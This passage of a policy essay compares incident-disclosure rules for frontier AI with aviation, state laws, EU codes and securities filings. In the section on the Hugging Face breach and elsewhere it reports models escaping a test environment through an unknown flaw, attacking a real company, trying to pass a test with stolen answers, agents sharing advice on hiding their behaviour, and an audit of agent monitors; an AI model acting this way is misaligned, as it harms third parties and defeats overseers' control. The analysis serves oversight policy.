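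People who use a free chatbot can easily switch to another, and they can see most everyday faults. Trout considers the ordinary reliability of consumer products fairly transparent, because reviewers and public rankings cover it closely. The exceptions include how companies use personal data and cases where a chatbot gradually reinforces a user's delusions. A user who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to notice the fault and may be especially attached to the product. Each free user also brings in little money, so a company has little to lose when one leaves, unless many leave together or the press covers the story.

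Downloadable models differ from both because the developer can't change or quietly roll back copies that other people already have. A quiet fix reaches only those who download the new version. Researchers can test an old copy years later, just as the expert in the General Motors case could compare old switches with new ones. This makes downloadable models the easiest kind to check against their developers' original claims.

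But the developer cannot see how people use those copies, so it may never learn of an incident that would otherwise have appeared in its own records. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can then blame them for whatever follows.

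## Which disclosure rules lead companies to report failures?

Customers and rivals seldom give a company a reason to announce a fault that nobody else has noticed, so many failures will come to light only if a rule requires or rewards reporting them. Such rules work best when they tie reporting to an event that is hard to dispute, such as an airbag deployment in the federal order on robotaxi crashes. The new American state laws on frontier AI depend instead on judgments about deception and catastrophic risk. Under those laws, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

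Rules also differ in who receives the report, whether the public sees it, what the penalty is for not reporting, and how much the law protects people who report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | Penalty for silence | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's voluntary system | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe, except accidents and crimes | NASA | Yes, without names | None | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations |
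| California | A critical safety incident | State emergency office | Yearly totals | Up to $1 million | Staff who manage these risks |
| New York, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | Yearly totals | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No section of its own |
| Illinois, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly totals | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Staff who manage these risks |
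| EU code of practice | A serious incident | EU AI Office and national authorities | No | Fines under the AI Act | EU whistleblower directive |
| American securities filings | A risk that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | Liability for misleading investors | SEC whistleblower programme |

### How pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known system for collecting mistakes that nobody else has noticed is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report unsafe events. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, had NASA run it. The system dates from 1975 and has received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine industries.

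Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet too high and comes back down before meeting any other aircraft. The pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA returns a dated slip as proof of the report. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, add the account to a database that anyone can search, and alert airlines or airports to the hazard if it looks serious.

If the FAA learns of a reported mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. FAA regulations also bar the agency from using the reports themselves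 as evidence for a penalty, except for accidents and crimes.

Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to NASA having no power to punish, and partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. The system collects mostly near misses, which far outnumber accidents. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm.

Confidentiality removes public pressure that might make airlines safer, because the near-miss reports in the database can't embarrass an airline they don't name. But without confidentiality, few pilots would volunteer an error that nobody saw, so the public would rarely hear about those errors anyway. Airlines must still report serious accidents, and federal investigators publish what they find.

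The trade-off looks similar for a company. In the earlier invented example, a company expected to lose $28 million by fixing a fault quietly and $40 million by announcing it. Suppose it could also report the fault to a regulator in confidence. If the fault later became public, the company might lose $60 million in reputation instead of $90 million, because nobody could accuse it of hiding the fault from the authorities. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss from repairing the fault and reporting it in confidence would be 10 + 0.2 × 60 = $22 million, so the company would report even without the threat of a fine. If reporting made a leak more likely and raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected loss would be $28 million, the same as for a quiet fix.

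The regulator would then know about the fault and could warn other companies, but customers would not know about it, and anyone it had already hurt would still not find out why. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

Copying the aviation system has proved hard. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. Some of the FAA's other programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI.

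Aviation's immunity covers the person who made the mistake. In AI, the people who notice a model misbehaving mostly didn't cause it, and they fear their employer more than a regulator. A similar system for AI staff would therefore need to protect them from dismissal, which NASA's system doesn't have to do.

### What the AI rules require

California's disclosure rules, set out in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), have applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, although some of its duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

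All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three define a "critical safety incident" in practically the same words. It means any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
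- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The New York and Illinois wording is better, because under California's a company can put off "discovering" an incident by keeping its investigation open, much as General Motors did for 20 months after measuring its faulty switches. In all three states, a developer must report an incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

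The required report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The public can't request it under state records laws. Instead, each state will publish a yearly summary that leaves out names, starting with California in 2027. If a state receives only one or two reports in a year, it may struggle to say anything useful in the summary without identifying the company.

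The fines are small, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face one. Smaller developers must report but can't be fined for failing to. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. In the invented example, that fine would add only $0.2 million to the average cost of a quiet fix. It would need to reach $60 million before a quiet fix cost as much on average as announcing the fault publicly.

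Legislators had considered larger penalties. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The state laws do more to discourage companies from weakening their commitments. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. It can also be fined for breaking its own framework. The possible fine gives the company some reason to keep its promises, but also gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

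### Two sets of European deadlines

Press accounts of the European deadlines differ, probably in part because there are two sets. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two, ten or 15 days for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, but those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that many of them have signed turns this into a number of days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

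| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes five-day and 15-day limits for reporting serious incidents. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still requires Meta to report serious incidents. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, not to the public.

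The European rule has a lower threshold than the American ones, since companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The possible fines are also larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the shared state definition to the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement. They easily ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had been hurt through theft of the weights or loss of control. The models had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which the laws list as one route to catastrophe, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

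That left deception, where a developer has to report only if every part of the definition applies:

- **The model deceived its developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. They may also simply have used every means available to complete the task, without trying to hide anything.
- **The test was not designed to provoke the deception.** This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
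- **The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm a little, and this breach was a long way from mass injury.

They concluded that the duty to report was doubtful. Later evidence strengthens the case that there was deception, since agents that used the German wiki had shared advice on hiding their behaviour. The models had also found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to escape, and then attacked a real company. One could reasonably argue that this made a catastrophic cyberattack look more likely than before, and a court might accept that argument.

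But before any court rules, the developer's own lawyers decide whether the law requires a report. OpenAI describes such a process in its governance framework. Staff use a broad internal definition of a safety incident, investigate, and then check whether they are legally required to report it. The legal definition is so uncertain that a lawyer can honestly conclude that no report is required. OpenAI announced the breach anyway, after Hugging Face had already made it public.

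Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition depends on facts a developer often can't know until somebody has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. Even a report required by law would leave out most of what outsiders wanted to know in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, and whether staff had seen earlier warnings. Investigators with legal powers may learn more. According to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the breach, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be kept.

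Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report information likely to change how governments or the public understand the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This rule would cover the Hugging Face breach, but "unexpected" is again open to dispute, because a company that had discussed a danger internally could claim to have expected it.

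Companies have exploited loose wording in disclosure rules to avoid reporting failures. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that avoided handing documents to the federal safety agency by denying that a fault was a defect or was related to safety. Some state laws on data breaches excused companies from notifying people if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. In Kesari's study, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

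A narrower trigger would be a specific event, such as a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins would all have qualified, whatever the models were trying to do. The German wiki incident might not have, because anyone could edit the site. To cover it, the rule would need a second trigger for agents that use outside websites without their developer's approval.

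### Why securities filings leave so much out

Listed American companies have long had to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this duty covers AI failures. They took incidents from three public databases, identified the companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of those companies.

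Two versions of Anthropic's Claude sorted both the incidents and the AI risks that companies had warned about into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main version agreed closely with a human coder. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident, but it did not mention the type involved in the Turkish incident either before or after it happened.

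| Had the company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, a gap that chance can't explain. Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the types of incident within each company and year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29% of the social harms in advance, but they disclosed 1%.

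The count overstates how much companies disclosed, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When an incident was of a type the company had already disclosed, the company left the relevant passage unchanged 45% of the time and changed it without adding anything about that risk another 44% of the time. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in a filing as events that had happened to them. That figure excludes blog posts and press statements, so companies told the public about more incidents than it suggests.

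The duty to inform investors has led companies to warn about more kinds of failure, but hardly ever to report an actual one. The share of incidents of a type the company never warned about fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

The study's databases depend on news coverage, so they miss incidents that journalists missed and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent because they had filed no annual reports with the SEC in the period. An incident in the "never" row isn't evidence that a company broke the law, because the researchers could not observe what each incident cost. They can't tell whether a company left out a risk that was trivial to it or one that its investors should have heard about.

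Company size probably explains some of the gaps. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72, and few single incidents would matter to either company's investors. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that regulators could make such harms matter to investors by imposing large fines. British authorities can already fine online platforms up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and European authorities up to 6%. A $1 million fine under the American state laws would be far too small to have this effect. The researchers also suggest requiring companies to disclose harm to other people even if it costs the company nothing.

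### Employees who know and auditors who check

Employees usually learn of a failure first, so protecting those who report can bring to light incidents that a company's lawyers have decided not to disclose. Laws in California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a breach of those laws or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They also bar contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

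California's law makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But this protection covers only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though an earlier draft also covered contractors. It applies only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power over the problem. This part of the law wouldn't protect a researcher who told an outside evaluator such as METR about the German wiki, because METR isn't one of those recipients and the wiki episode probably posed no catastrophic risk. Other Californian employees can still rely on a general law that protects people who report legal violations to the government.

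None of the three AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward, although rewards seem to have led more American healthcare employees to expose fraud. If an AI researcher received 30% of the money recovered, the top rate in healthcare, they would get at most $300,000 for a first violation, which is probably too little to make up for a lost career. In New York and Illinois, they could get up to $900,000 for a later violation.

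Outside auditors can find failures without anyone risking their job. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework and the law's publication rules. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

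This leaves two weaknesses. First, the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the following year, much as drivers in New York favoured garages that passed their cars. Second, the law's audit section covers the framework and published reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would see whether the company had followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but the law doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the company had reported every incident it should have.

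Auditors can find more when they test systems as well as read documents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a benefit of giving outsiders access. Anthropic allowed the work voluntarily. California considered requiring annual audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

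### Making companies look

A duty to report known failures can give a company a reason not to look for them, as the economics of testing predicts. The state laws create some of this risk. California, for example, requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report.

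The framework limits this a little, since a developer must say how it will assess such risks and can be fined for not doing what it said. But each developer decides how demanding its tests are, and an Illinois auditor could only check the company against its own standard. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum content, companies gain by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. They also propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems doesn't suffer for finding them.

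A minimum duty to search records would take the largest companies little work, since Anthropic's staff needed only a day to find its first three break-ins. A rule could require every frontier developer to keep records of its tests, search them whenever a rival reports a new kind of failure, and state how many records it had searched. A company that reported no failures would then at least have told regulators that it had looked for them.

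A company can also pass minimum tests and do no further testing. A regulator would have to update the tests as models change, and the state agencies have little power to do that. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to let agencies revise what developers must report and in how much detail.

### The case against wider duties

Disclosure can reveal secrets that have nothing to do with safety. Charnock and colleagues note that rivals could learn about a new model long before its release from figures on how its developer divides computing power. If the figures showed a sudden shift towards automating research, rivals might speed up their own work. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help criminals, or the models themselves, to evade them.

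Their remedy is to publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This probably removes most of the risk to trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that it can't remove a company's fear of what a regulator will think. It also reduces public scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach on blogs and social media.

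Secrecy inside government can also keep a report from officials who could use it. Illinois, for instance, restricts reports on a developer's internal use of its models to officials with a specific need to know. State agencies have few people who could evaluate such a report, and Arnold and Llerena think the federal government should receive those that bear on national security.

Cost is a weaker objection to the current rules because the reports they require are so short. Wider duties would cost more, especially if companies had to file detailed accounts with several governments while still containing a failure. Law firms disagree about how serious the overlap is. Wiley stresses that New York's law adds another distinct standard, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine says the three states have in effect created a national standard. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report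 after the emergency, along with regular reports on less urgent matters.

Too many reports can also bury the important ones. Requiring a report for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan initially flagged would have overwhelmed any regulator, while requiring one for each time a model broke into another organisation's systems would have produced four reports.
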